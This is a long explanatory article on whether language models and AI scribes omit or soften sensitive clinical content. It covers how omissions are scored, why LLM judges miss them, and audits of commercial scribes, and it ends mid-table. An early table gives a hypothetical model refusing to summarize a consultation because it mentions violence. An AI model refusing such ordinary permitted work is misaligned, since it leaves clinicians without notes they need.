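# Do language models systematically omit stigmatized or emotionally sensitive content when summarizing?

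## What it means for a summary to leave out sensitive content

People increasingly use language models to summarize long documents and conversations. Doctors use them to draft notes of consultations, social workers to condense years of case records, and researchers and journalists to work through interviews and news reports. Some of this material concerns mental illness, drug use, abuse or sex. The question is whether models drop or tone down such content more often than comparable content that wouldn't embarrass or upset anyone.

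An invented consultation makes the possibilities concrete. A woman sees her family doctor about her right knee, which has hurt for three weeks, mostly on stairs. She mentions that another doctor started her on naproxen, an anti-inflammatory tablet, last week. When the doctor asks about alcohol, she answers that she drinks a bottle of wine most nights. As she gets up to leave she adds that her partner has hit her twice this month and that she is afraid to go home. A language model working from a transcript could produce any of these outputs:

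| Type of output | Text |
|---|---|
| Complete | Right knee pain for three weeks, worse on stairs. Started naproxen last week. Drinks a bottle of wine most nights. Partner has hit her twice this month; afraid to go home. |
| Omission | Right knee pain for three weeks, worse on stairs. Started naproxen last week. Drinks a bottle of wine most nights. |
| Softening | Right knee pain for three weeks, worse on stairs. Started naproxen last week. Drinks a bottle of wine most nights. Some stress at home. |
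| Refusal | I can't summarize this text because it describes violence. |

An omission is a fact that the source establishes and the summary does not state. Softening keeps the fact but states it more vaguely or mildly than the source did. A doctor who reads "some stress at home" has a hint, but no particular reason to ask whether the patient is safe. In a refusal, the model or a filter around it declines to process the text. The doctor can see that the note is missing and write one, whereas a note that omits violence at home looks complete. Commission is the opposite error to omission, a statement that the source does not support, such as "feels safe at home".

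These categories overlap. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023), a method for scoring omissions in medical notes, counts a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, so "pain" in place of "severe pain" is an omission. By that rule "stress at home" is also an omission, so an omission rate from this method can include a good deal of softening. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) sorted physicians' comments on AI summaries of patient charts. It classified one case as a hallucination because a cardiology note had "severe" narrowing of a heart valve and the summary had "moderate". "Moderate" is milder, but it is also false, because the two words are different grades on a scale.

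### How a model comes to write a summary

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. In the first stage of training, developers have it predict the next fragment of text across enormous quantities of writing, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The model learns how many kinds of text usually go, including medical notes. In the next stage, called post-training, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then reward outputs that human raters or automatic checks prefer and penalize the others. The ability to follow instructions comes largely from this stage, as do most safety rules, including rules about when to decline a request. Companies often add separate filters that block certain inputs or outputs.

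To summarize a text, a language model takes it in with an instruction ("write this consultation up as a clinical note") and generates the summary piece by piece. Each piece depends on the source, the instruction and the words already written. Some recent models write out intermediate reasoning first. The basic procedure does not require a model to list the facts in the source and account for each one.

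An AI scribe puts several other steps in front of this one. The term covers products that turn a recorded clinical conversation into a draft medical note; NHS England's *AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* also uses the name "ambient scribes". Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes the usual sequence:

1. A microphone picks up the conversation and the device converts the sound to digital data.
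2. Speech recognition software produces a transcript, choosing words that fit both the sound and the statistics of language, and further processing may assign the sentences to speakers.
3. A language model turns the transcript into a note in the required format, and the clinician reviews it.

Each step works only on what the previous step delivered. Kuhn lists gestures, side remarks and overlapping speech among the things that may never become usable input. If the woman in the example lowers her voice at the door, or points to a bruise without explaining it, the violence may not reach the language model. If it doesn't, a test that finds it missing from the scribe's note provides no evidence about how language models treat violence.

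### Sensitive facts and stigmatizing words

Sensitive content means facts that a person may be judged for or find distressing, such as mental illness, substance use, abuse, self-harm or sexual history. In the example, the drinking and the violence are sensitive, while the knee pain and the naproxen are neutral.

There is no definitive list of sensitive facts. In *What do patients consider sensitive health information*, Simola, Kujala and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,459 users of Finland's national patient portal. Those who considered some health information especially sensitive could say what kind in their own words. Of the 1,296 who did, 61.3% mentioned mental health and 8.3% intimate health, but 17.5% described all health information as sensitive. Respondents who had received mental health care were much more likely than other patients to consider some information especially sensitive (53.2%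 versus 28.8%). Many answers depended on who would see the record. One person did not want everything shared with occupational health, and another feared that a note of a memory disorder would change how people treated them. *Physicians' Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set*, a study of how physicians categorize sensitive health data, gives a broader list of what patients wish to restrict, including disabilities, genetic diseases and infectious diseases. Two research teams could therefore report different omission rates for the same summaries if one counted only psychiatric and substance-use facts and the other also counted infections.

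Stigmatizing language is wording that blames, doubts or demeans a person, as distinct from the fact it refers to. Suppose the woman's old notes call her "a known alcoholic". A summary that says she "drinks a bottle of wine most nights" removes the label but keeps the fact that she drinks. Leaving out both the label and the drinking would be an omission.

There are good reasons to remove the label. *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems* defends attention to such wording against the charge of "word policing", arguing that language affects how people feel about and react to drinking problems. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that clinicians respond more negatively to "substance abuser" than to "substance use disorder". The stigmatizing terms are also very common. Sethi and colleagues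 assembled about 77,000 intensive care notes, half of them chosen because they contained such language. "Etoh abuse" (from ethanol) appeared in 16,630 of the notes and "alcohol abuse" in 11,848.

Word counts can't be used to distinguish respectful rewording from omission. If "abuse" appears less often in a set of summaries than in the sources, the model may have replaced it with "alcohol use disorder" or left out the drinking altogether. Word lists also do badly at finding stigmatizing terms when context matters. Sethi and colleagues tested a keyword search on notes that all contained a suspect term, some used harmlessly (a "junky" cough, for instance). The search scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.90 for a language model they had trained for the task.

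### What "systematic" requires

Every summary omits something. Schumacher and colleagues describe a 49-year-old woman with fatigue and dizziness whose AI-written history left out facts from her conversation with the doctor, including that her hemoglobin was low and that she had been to Vermont to explore the mountains. Their method gives the missing hemoglobin the full penalty of 1 and the missing trip 0.1. They add that the trip might be critical if the doctor suspected Lyme disease, which ticks carry, so whether an omission is an error is partly a clinical judgment.

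Omission of sensitive content is systematic only if it recurs across many texts and repeated runs, because a model can summarize the same text differently each time. It must also depend on the fact's sensitivity, not on something that merely accompanies it. In the example, the knee is the reason for the visit and takes up most of the talk, while the violence comes up once, at the end, off the topic. A model that drops whatever comes up once, late and off the topic will drop the violence, and would have dropped a remark about a cat allergy in the same spot. Selective omission means omitting sensitive facts at a higher rate than neutral facts of equal importance, position and repetition, whether or not the omission is intentional.

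Discussions of the subject tend to run together three claims:

- Models often omit sensitive facts.
- Models omit sensitive facts more often than matched neutral facts.
- Models omit sensitive facts more often for some groups of people than for others.

Any of these could be true while the other two are false, and they call for different evidence.

Counting what is missing from summaries of sources with known contents is enough to show that models often omit sensitive facts. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) provides such a count. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave the same two simulated recordings to every company bidding to supply AI scribes, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Notes from 17 of the 20 approved products missed key details about the patients' mental health in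 at least one of the two tests. That is a high proportion, though it rests on only two recordings. It does not show whether the products omitted sensitive details selectively, because the report gives no matching count of missing neutral details. Notes from 12 of the 20 products also had a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, so the errors were not limited to mental health.

Single cases are even weaker evidence. Kahl and colleagues analyzed comments on 147 chart summaries; 46 comments concerned missing information and only 5 concerned hallucination. One physician noted that a summary didn't mention a patient's evaluation for a kidney transplant, a serious but neutral medical fact. Another noted that a summary left out premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe premenstrual condition that affects mood, and wondered whether the model was biased against considering women's symptoms.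 It may be, but a tool that omits transplant evaluations will also omit some psychiatric and gynecological diagnoses, even without such bias.

Showing that a model selectively omits sensitive content requires a matched comparison. A researcher could replace the sentence about the partner with one in the same place that is about as important to the doctor, such as "she has fainted twice this month and is afraid to drive", then run the model many times on both versions and compare how often the summaries include each fact. The hard part is agreeing that the two facts are equally important. Few studies have attempted anything like this, which is the main reason the question is still hard to answer.

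Researchers usually test for differences between groups with a counterfactual test, in which they run a model on two versions of a text that differ in one attribute of the person, such as gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with the care records of 617 older people in London. Summaries by Google's Gemma put more emphasis on physical and mental health problems when the person was a man, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. This is good evidence that emphasis can depend on who is being described, at least in one model from 2024. It does not show whether either model omits mental health problems more often than, say, mobility problems. Rickman also excluded records that mention domestic violence, because the situations would not be comparable with the genders swapped, so the experiment doesn't apply to the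 disclosure in the example.

For anyone deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe, the most practical question may be whether models omit sensitive facts more than human writers do. Answering it requires human and machine summaries of the same encounters, checked against the same source. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* comes close to this comparison. It finds that human-made reference summaries were notably more patient-centered than AI ones, and concludes that current models are poorly equipped to capture personal, emotional and value-based information. However, reference summaries made for a study are a demanding standard, and an ordinary clinical note written at the end of a long day might not meet it. Simola and colleagues note from earlier research that clinicians also sometimes leave out or generalize sensitive details.

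### Why omission matters, and why some of it is wanted

The most serious risk is that a reader misses a danger to someone's life. In *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and Ha (2026) give a hypothetical example in which the summary of a counseling session mentions the client's anxiety and poor sleep but omits the hopelessness and the concern about self-harm. A colleague who read only the summary would think the case was fairly routine. Yang and Ha propose checking every AI summary for missing high-risk content before it enters the record.

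Other harms are slower. Rickman points out that care services allocate help according to need, and they judge need partly from records. If a summary reduces a person's depression to "low mood at times", that person may get fewer hours of support. In the knee consultation, leaving out the drinking would matter even for treating the knee, because heavy drinking raises the risk of stomach bleeding with naproxen.

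The main safeguard is the clinician's review. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check the notes every time they use a scribe. Review works less well against omissions than against inventions because, as Kuhn observes, a draft may contain no sign of what is missing. NHS England also leaves professionals free not to use a scribe in highly sensitive conversations. That is sensible, but it means that data on scribes in everyday use may lack the consultations most relevant to the question.

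A careful writer would leave out some sensitive content. One of the Finnish respondents saw no reason why staff treating a broken wrist should read about a visit to the gynecologist. NHS England asks clinicians to remove information about third parties that the record does not need. The clearest case is domestic abuse, where someone can get hurt if the wrong person reads a disclosure. Feder, Shacklock and Johnson (2021), in *Guidance on recording domestic abuse in the electronic medical record*, advise British general practices to record a victim's disclosure in her own words, which rules out paraphrases such as "stress at home". They also advise hiding every mention of abuse from online access and taking care that it does not appear inappropriately on a summary printed for a hospital admission, because the perpetrator may see the page.

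A model should keep the sentence about the violent partner in a summary for the doctor's own record, but may need to omit it from the one the woman takes home. Anyone testing for omissions therefore has to decide who will read the summary, and for what purpose, before counting what is missing.

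## How missing content is detected and compared

To count what a summary leaves out, a tester first decides who will read it and why, then lists the facts in the source, grades how much each one matters to that reader, and checks each against the summary. Automatic similarity scores, which measure how closely a summary resembles one written by a person, are a poor substitute for this process. Schumacher and colleagues found no significant correlation between two common similarity scores and the number of facts that GPT-4's summaries left out.

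### Listing and weighting the facts

Researchers had already split AI-written text into single facts in order to find invented ones. In 2023 MED-OMIT applied the idea to omissions in medical summaries, and later methods build on it. A language model (GPT-4 in the original tests) carries out every step:

1. It reads the conversation, not the summary, and lists the facts one by one.
2. It reads the conversation again and proposes up to ten possible diagnoses, including unlikely ones.
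3. It grades each fact by how much those diagnoses would change without it. A critical fact weighs 1, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
4. It groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis, then divides each group according to the bodily process the facts point to. A fact's uniqueness score is 1 divided by the number of facts in its subgroup.
5. It compares the list with the summary and reports which facts are missing.

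Each missing fact adds its importance weight or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger, to the summary's total penalty. Suppose fever, headache and chills all suggest inflammation. Each has a uniqueness score of 1/3, because a doctor who missed one could still infer the inflammation from the other two. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that supports a Listeria infection, it scores 1 even when the infection is unlikely.

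On simulated consultations, GPT-4's summaries left out 3.7 facts on average, with a total weight of 2.4. Summaries by Llama 2, an older open model, left out 9.8. Three physicians checked a sample of 330 facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The second figure probably overstates agreement, since the physicians saw GPT-4's grade already filled in and changed it only if they disagreed.

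Weights that depend on the diagnosis can badly undervalue a disclosure of abuse. In the knee consultation, the simulated diagnoses would be conditions like arthritis or torn cartilage. Knowing that the pain is worse on stairs helps to distinguish between them. (In one of MED-OMIT's examples, a woman with an injured leg avoided stairs, and GPT-4 and two of the three physicians graded that detail as critical.) Knowing that the patient's partner has hit her twice doesn't help unless the injury came from an assault, so the violence would probably be classed as "other". A summary would then lose 0.1 points for omitting the violence and 1 point for omitting the pain on stairs.

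The uniqueness score might keep the disclosure from being overlooked. If the ten diagnoses included an injury from an assault, the violence could be the only fact supporting that diagnosis and would then score 1. But the model would have to list assault for a patient who came in about a fall on the stairs.

MED-OMIT's weighting suits its purpose, which is to score the part of a note that doctors use to reach a diagnosis. Any score based on a single outcome likewise misses omissions that don't affect that outcome. *DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) evaluated summaries of hospital admission notes by how well a model could predict heart failure from them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions averaged 0.94 from the full notes and 0.90 from summaries about a fifth as long. That is impressive for heart failure, but the summaries could have dropped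 every mention of abuse or self-harm with little effect on the score.

### Agreeing on what matters

An alternative is to grade a fact by what the next reader might do without it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wrote such a rubric for consultation notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A fact is critical if getting it wrong could plausibly change what the next clinician does or if the error removes a safeguard. It is supporting if the error only makes the record worse, and peripheral if the error has no clinical consequence. Violence at home should meet either criterion for a critical fact. But the rubric's examples of supporting facts include social context such as living alone, so a grader who treated the violence as social context might rate it as only supporting.

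Without a rubric, models agree on which details are important only slightly more than chance. Fox and colleagues had two successive models from one family grade the same 171 details. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most grades were high. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.177. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

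With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on a larger set of details. Because both the models and the details had changed, the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. A comparison closer to the original gave 0.50 to 0.56, still much better than 0.177. A clinician who had no other part in the study used the rubric to grade 12 findings from a related audit. The clinician's grades matched the existing ones on 9 findings and were one grade away on the other 3.

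Any matched comparison of sensitive and neutral facts depends on judging which facts are equally important. If one model makes that judgment without a written standard, a different model might well pair the facts differently.

### Where the list of facts comes from

Many evaluations skip the fact list and treat a clinician's note as the correct answer. Fox and colleagues had a model check 98 such notes against transcripts of the consultations, which were simulated and came from two public collections. Every note had at least one discrepancy serious enough to affect how a reader understood or managed the patient's condition. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. These counts may be somewhat high because the audit was strict and the notes in the first collection are deliberately terse.

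Comparing an AI summary with a clinician's reference note can miss omissions of sensitive content. Simola and colleagues note that clinicians sometimes leave out or generalize sensitive details themselves. If an AI summary has the same gaps, it will match the reference note and the test will record no omission.

Building the list from the transcript avoids this, but requires deciding how long the list should be. For 27 consultations that Fox and colleagues had written themselves, an AI model working only from the transcripts recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human-written lists. Its lists were also much longer, with 42 facts per consultation compared with 24 on the human-written ones. Some of the extra facts were trivial, but the human authors had overlooked others, mostly safety advice and symptoms the patient had denied. The same summaries would therefore have different omission rates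 depending on which list was used.

The method also risks circularity, because if the model that writes the list skips a disclosure, nobody will look for it in the summary. The 99.4% recovery rate is only partly reassuring, since it covers facts of every kind and a model could miss a few percent of disclosures without lowering it much. A study of sensitive content should have people read the transcripts for disclosures before any model makes a list.

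### Why language models overlook omissions

The usual way to check summaries in bulk is with an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the source and the summary and reports problems. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has a note that they had corrected and checked for completeness, and a copy with one deliberate error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and a commission, meaning an added or altered statement, in the other 202.

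They tried eight judge designs, made by combining three choices:

- whether the judge looks only for unsupported statements or also for missing information;
- whether it answers yes or no or gives a score from 0 to 10;
- whether the tester asks it once or combines eight answers.

The main measure is how often a judge ranked the flawed copy below the complete version, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on errors of commission but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A judge from a second model family, tested with two of the designs, showed the same pattern, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on errors of commission and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

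In ordinary use, the judge has no complete version of the note to compare with, and it performs worse. One design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Designs that raised fewer false alarms caught almost no omissions. Rewording the instructions and using software to search for better ones did not fix this. Letting the judge reason at length before answering raised one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs, but its score on commissions also rose, so the gap between the two remained.

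Models also miss omissions outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, and asked which were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed deletions and false reports, though the task should have been easy because the model had both versions and didn't have to deal with judgment or paraphrase. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested found almost all of them, scoring about 99.5.

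Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of a text. Attention selects those parts using a "key" computed for each piece of text. An inserted line's keys can stand out, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the edited copy for attention to select. Scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each deletion, which fits this explanation. The evidence is only suggestive, because a placeholder also shows where the gap is, which would help under almost any explanation.

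The models in that experiment date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well be better at comparing two documents. But some of the apparent improvement in newer judges may come from guessing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with wrong items added and some with right ones removed. Smaller models caught the wrong items six to seven times as often as the missing ones. For a leading model the ratio was only about 1.5, but much of the change came from the model suggesting more items to add, even to complete lists.

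Human reviewers also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of factual errors. This is some evidence against the idea that clinicians miss omissions more often than invented content, although reviewing a message is a different task from checking a note against a consultation.

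### Checking one fact at a time

Judges do better when they check for specific facts than when they are asked whether anything is missing. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, which is much like MED-OMIT, a model first lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second stage removes unsupported facts and grades the rest with the rubric. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. A cheaper alternative is one long prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and check each of them before scoring the note.

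| Checking method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge giving an overall score (best design) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Judge answering yes or no (best design) | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both fact-by-fact methods are clearly better than the others, but neither is good. Even when the missing fact was critical, the pipeline caught 40% of omissions and the single prompt 59%. Most of the improvement seems to come from judging each fact separately. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, it closed only about a third of the gap with the pipeline.

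The results on real notes are harder to interpret. Among 261 notes from three commercial AI scribes, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission and 22% of those in which an earlier audit had found no problems. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. Fox and colleagues work for a company that sells evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves, though they have released the benchmark and its judgments for others to check. They classified missing facts by importance and by how much of each appeared elsewhere in the note, but not by sensitivity, so the study does not show whether judges are worse at noticing a missing sensitive disclosure than a missing blood pressure reading.

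Both methods did poorly on the 57 pairs in which Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact but left a second one elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of these pairs and the single prompt flagged 4. In nearly all of them, the remaining statement was under a different heading. For example, the heavy drinking in the knee consultation might be missing from the patient's history but remain in the plan as "advised to cut down from a bottle of wine most nights".

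Whether that is a failure depends on how a study defines omission. If an omission is a fact that appears nowhere in the summary, the drinking was moved rather than omitted, and the judge is right not to flag it. A doctor who looks only at the history would still miss it. A study needs to decide in advance whether to count moved facts as omissions. Restated facts do not explain the judges' poor results overall, since the best of the eight designs scored only 0.69 on facts missing from the entire note.

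### Comparing sensitive facts with matched neutral ones

An omission rate is the number of missing facts divided by the number of facts the tester looked for. If a model selectively omits sensitive facts, its omission rate is higher for those facts than for the matched neutral ones.

Suppose a researcher collects 200 texts, each containing one sensitive fact and one matched neutral fact, and has a model summarize each text once. The summaries leave out 30 of the sensitive facts (15%) and 18 of the neutral ones (9%), a gap of 6 percentage points. These invented results break down as follows:

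| | Neutral fact missing | Neutral fact present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive fact missing** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Sensitive fact present** | 12 | 158 | 170 |
| **Total** | 18 | 182 | 200 |

In 164 of the texts, the model kept both the sensitive fact and the neutral one or dropped both, so these texts don't show which kind it drops more readily. It dropped only one fact in the other 36. If sensitivity made no difference, the dropped fact should be the sensitive one in about half of these, or 18. The model dropped the sensitive fact in 24 and the neutral fact in 12.

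McNemar's test measures how surprising that split is. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (24 − 12)² / 36 = 4.0. A value at least that large would occur by chance about 4.6% of the time (p = 0.046), just below the conventional 5% threshold. An exact version of the test, which suits small counts better, gives about 6.5%, just above the threshold. The data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from almost zero to about 12 points, so this is only weak evidence of a difference, and more texts are needed.

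Summarizing each of the 200 texts ten times would give a better estimate of how the model treats those texts, but the 2,000 summaries would not be 2,000 independent observations. Fox and colleagues had this problem with their judges. When they pooled three runs, two judge designs seemed to flag notes with omissions more often than complete notes, by about three standard errors. Counting each note once reduced the difference to between 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

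A gap of 6 points also doesn't show that the model is more selective than a person. Suppose clinicians summarize the same 200 texts and omit 12% of the sensitive facts and 7% of the neutral ones. Their gap is 5 points, so the model's gap is only 1 point larger than that of the people it might replace, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero with 200 texts. The model would still omit more of the sensitive facts than the clinicians (15% against 12%), mainly because it omits more of everything, and that 15% is the figure that matters most to a patient.

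This assumes that the checker finds every omission. Suppose it catches only 40% of each kind. The observed omission rates would fall from 15% to 6% for sensitive facts and from 9% to 3.6% for neutral ones, shrinking the gap from 6 points to 2.4. The comparison is distorted more if the checker is better at finding one kind than the other. If it caught 60% of the missing neutral facts, perhaps because many are drug names and doses, and 36% of the missing sensitive ones, both observed rates would be 5.4% and the results would show no selective omission. The opposite imbalance could create a gap where none exists.

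Human reviewers should check at least a sample of both sensitive and non-sensitive facts, without knowing which ones the study counts as sensitive. They also need the same instructions for both, since the standard reviewers apply can change error counts severalfold.

### What can produce a false gap

Sensitive facts differ from neutral ones in many ways besides being sensitive. Suppose a model omits 4% of facts from the main part of a consultation and 20% of facts from the very end, regardless of content. If 60% of the sensitive facts in a set of recordings come at the end, but only 20% of the neutral ones do, the model will omit 13.6% of the sensitive facts and 7.2% of the neutral ones, a gap of 6.4 percentage points due to position alone.

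Repetition in the source can have the same effect. Repetition within the summary also matters, because a fact stated twice can lose one mention without being omitted. In Fox and colleagues' complete notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

Long sources are harder to summarize fully. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, had physicians rate AI summaries of real patients' notes on nine qualities. Ratings for thoroughness fell as the notes got longer (a correlation of −0.31). If people with a history of mental illness or addiction tend to have longer records, a study that compared their summaries with other people's could find more omissions because of length alone. Comparing a sensitive fact with a neutral one from the same text removes this problem.

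Summary length can also hide or exaggerate a gap. A model may keep both facts in every pair when it has room for thirty facts and drop both when it has room for three, so a difference can appear only at lengths in between. Researchers should test several lengths, which also provides evidence about salience, the priority the model gives each fact.

Importance is the hardest of these to match, because the grades themselves may undervalue sensitive facts. Under diagnosis-based weights, the violence in the knee consultation would have about the same importance as the trip to Vermont in MED-OMIT's example (0.1). Researchers who paired those two facts could find that a model dropped both at the same rate and conclude that it was not selective, even though it had omitted a danger to the patient as often as a holiday. This risk is lower if clinicians match the facts by what they would do about each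 one, before anyone sees the summaries.

Replacing the violence with a fainting spell at the same point in the transcript, as described earlier, controls for position, repetition and source length. But the new sentence has to fit the rest of the conversation. If a doctor later offers the number of a women's shelter, the fainting version will read oddly, and the model may respond to that oddness.

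### Scoring softening separately

A yes-or-no check has to count a softened fact as either present or missing, so it can't record a partial omission. In one MED-OMIT example, a patient's depression "has moments of highs and lows". The summary included the depression, its medication and the periods of low mood, but not the highs. GPT-4, restricted to yes or no, counted the fact as missing, while one physician counted it as included and two chose "partially". The omission could be clinically relevant because unusual highs can be a sign of bipolar disorder.

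For 35 of the 330 facts that the physicians checked, GPT-4 reported an omission and the physician answered "partially". These cases account for about half of all the disagreements over what was missing.

The rule for scoring vague statements could decide a study's result. Suppose a model states every neutral fact exactly and includes every disclosure, but states one in five disclosures vaguely. A strict rule would count the vague statements as omissions and give a 20% omission rate for sensitive facts, while a lenient rule would give 0%. Scoring softening separately would show that the model softens 20% of disclosures and omits none, so studies need at least three scores (fully stated, softened and absent). They also need to compare the softening of disclosures with that of matched neutral facts, which can lose detail too, as when "severe knee pain" becomes "knee pain".

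The middle category is difficult to apply consistently. Fox and colleagues included a "partial" verdict in their pipeline, but the pattern they first saw in those verdicts did not replicate on new notes. Testers can make the decision more concrete by writing down in advance what a reader needs to know about each fact. For the violence in the knee consultation, that might be who did it, what he did, how often, and whether the patient is in danger now. "Partner has been violent" keeps who did it and part of what he did. "Some stress at home" keeps none of these details, so a tester could reasonably count it as an omission.

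Wording also needs its own score. Croxford and colleagues' rating scale has one item for whether a summary covers all the relevant issues and another for whether it is free of stigmatizing language. A summary that never mentions the patient's drinking would easily pass the language item, so only the coverage item could detect the omission.

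## Tests of clinical note-writing systems and record summarizers

### Missing mental health details in Ontario

Supply Ontario's test of AI scribes is some of the most direct evidence that commercial products leave out mental health information. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 17 of the 20 approved products missed key mental health details in at least one of two simulated consultations, and 6 of those missed them in both. If each product submitted one note per recording, 23 of the 40 notes lacked key mental health details.

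These figures include both notes that left out a problem and notes that mentioned it without key details, so they mix omission with softening. The Auditor General doesn't say what the missing details were, and leaving out thoughts of suicide is a much more serious error than leaving out how long a patient has felt low.

The medical professionals who evaluated the notes also found the opposite error, with nine products adding things that nobody had said in the recordings. Some additions were physical findings, such as "no masses found". Others were psychiatric, including anxiety and a referral for therapy, so the products that added them were not consistently avoiding mental health content.

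The results could arise even if the scribes omitted mental health details no more often than other details. Both recordings evidently included mental health problems, and a consultation about depression gives a scribe many chances to miss a detail about depression. Suppose each consultation had six key mental health details and every product missed each one 13% of the time, the same rate as for any other key detail (both numbers are invented). About 57% of the notes would then miss at least one mental health detail. Among 20 products, about 16 would have a gap in at least one test and 6 in both, which is very close to what the evaluators found.

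The test may also have understated how much these products omit. Companies generated the notes without the evaluators watching and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General pointed out that a company could have processed each recording several times or altered the output, either of which would presumably have made the notes more complete. Accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points available and had no minimum score, which helps explain how products with such gaps won approval.

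Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General's recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying the existing weights were appropriate. It agreed to set minimum scores in future technical evaluations and to consider live demonstrations. It also said it would explore with vendors whether scribes could require doctors to confirm they had reviewed each note.

*AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) describes how physicians objected to the report for other reasons. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe for Alberta's health system, said that the tests took place in 2024 and that models had become much more accurate since. Li and Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association, also stressed that doctors are responsible for checking and correcting every draft.

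Li's point about dates is a good reason not to treat 17 out of 20 as the current failure rate. The argument about review is about whether an omission reaches the patient's record, not whether the scribe makes it.

### Errors in three newer scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also built the benchmark for LLM judges, tested three commercial scribes on a much larger scale in *One note in three*. They used 142 consultations: 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves. One product wrote two versions of each note, so there were 565 notes in all, most of them from August 2026.

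The researchers used language models to find and check the errors:

1. One model examined each note and its transcript 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to review.
2. Two models from different developers tried to refute each of these. If they disagreed, a third model decided.
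3. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

Several findings often described the same mistake, and the researchers estimate there were about 265 distinct errors. A physician on the research team accepted 20 of 21 sampled findings as genuine, and an independent clinician accepted all 12 in a separate sample.

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one case the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and the note listed a blood pressure drug instead. Another 93 findings concerned invented identities. When one patient's name was inaudible in the recording, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the name and sex. Two of the products also reported physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Not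 counting invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still had at least one error.

Fox and colleagues sorted the findings into 17 groups, none of which is about mental health, substance use, abuse or sexual history. The closest group contains 16 findings in which notes left out advice about staying off work or getting a sick note.

This is only very weak evidence that the scribes preserved sensitive facts. The researchers used software to group the findings by similarity, and they worded its input to emphasize the type of failure rather than the clinical topic. Each group also needed at least ten findings, so a few omitted disclosures about drinking could be scattered among the other groups or the 55 findings that the software left ungrouped. The researchers don't report how many of the consultations contained sensitive disclosures, so there may have been few to omit. They also did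 not search for stigmatizing language.

All 618 findings are public, with supporting quotations from the transcripts, so other researchers could sort them by topic to see whether any of the confirmed omissions were sensitive. To calculate an omission rate, they would also have to go through the 142 transcripts and count the sensitive facts that the scribes could have included.

### How the review standard changes the count

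The figure of one note in three depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues showed this by reviewing 1,295 of the possible errors again, from a sample of 115 notes, with the same model, notes and transcripts but a different instruction. The original instruction was to refute each error if there was any defensible way to do so, and to reject it when in doubt. The new one was to keep an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

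| Reviewer | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Less strict model, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
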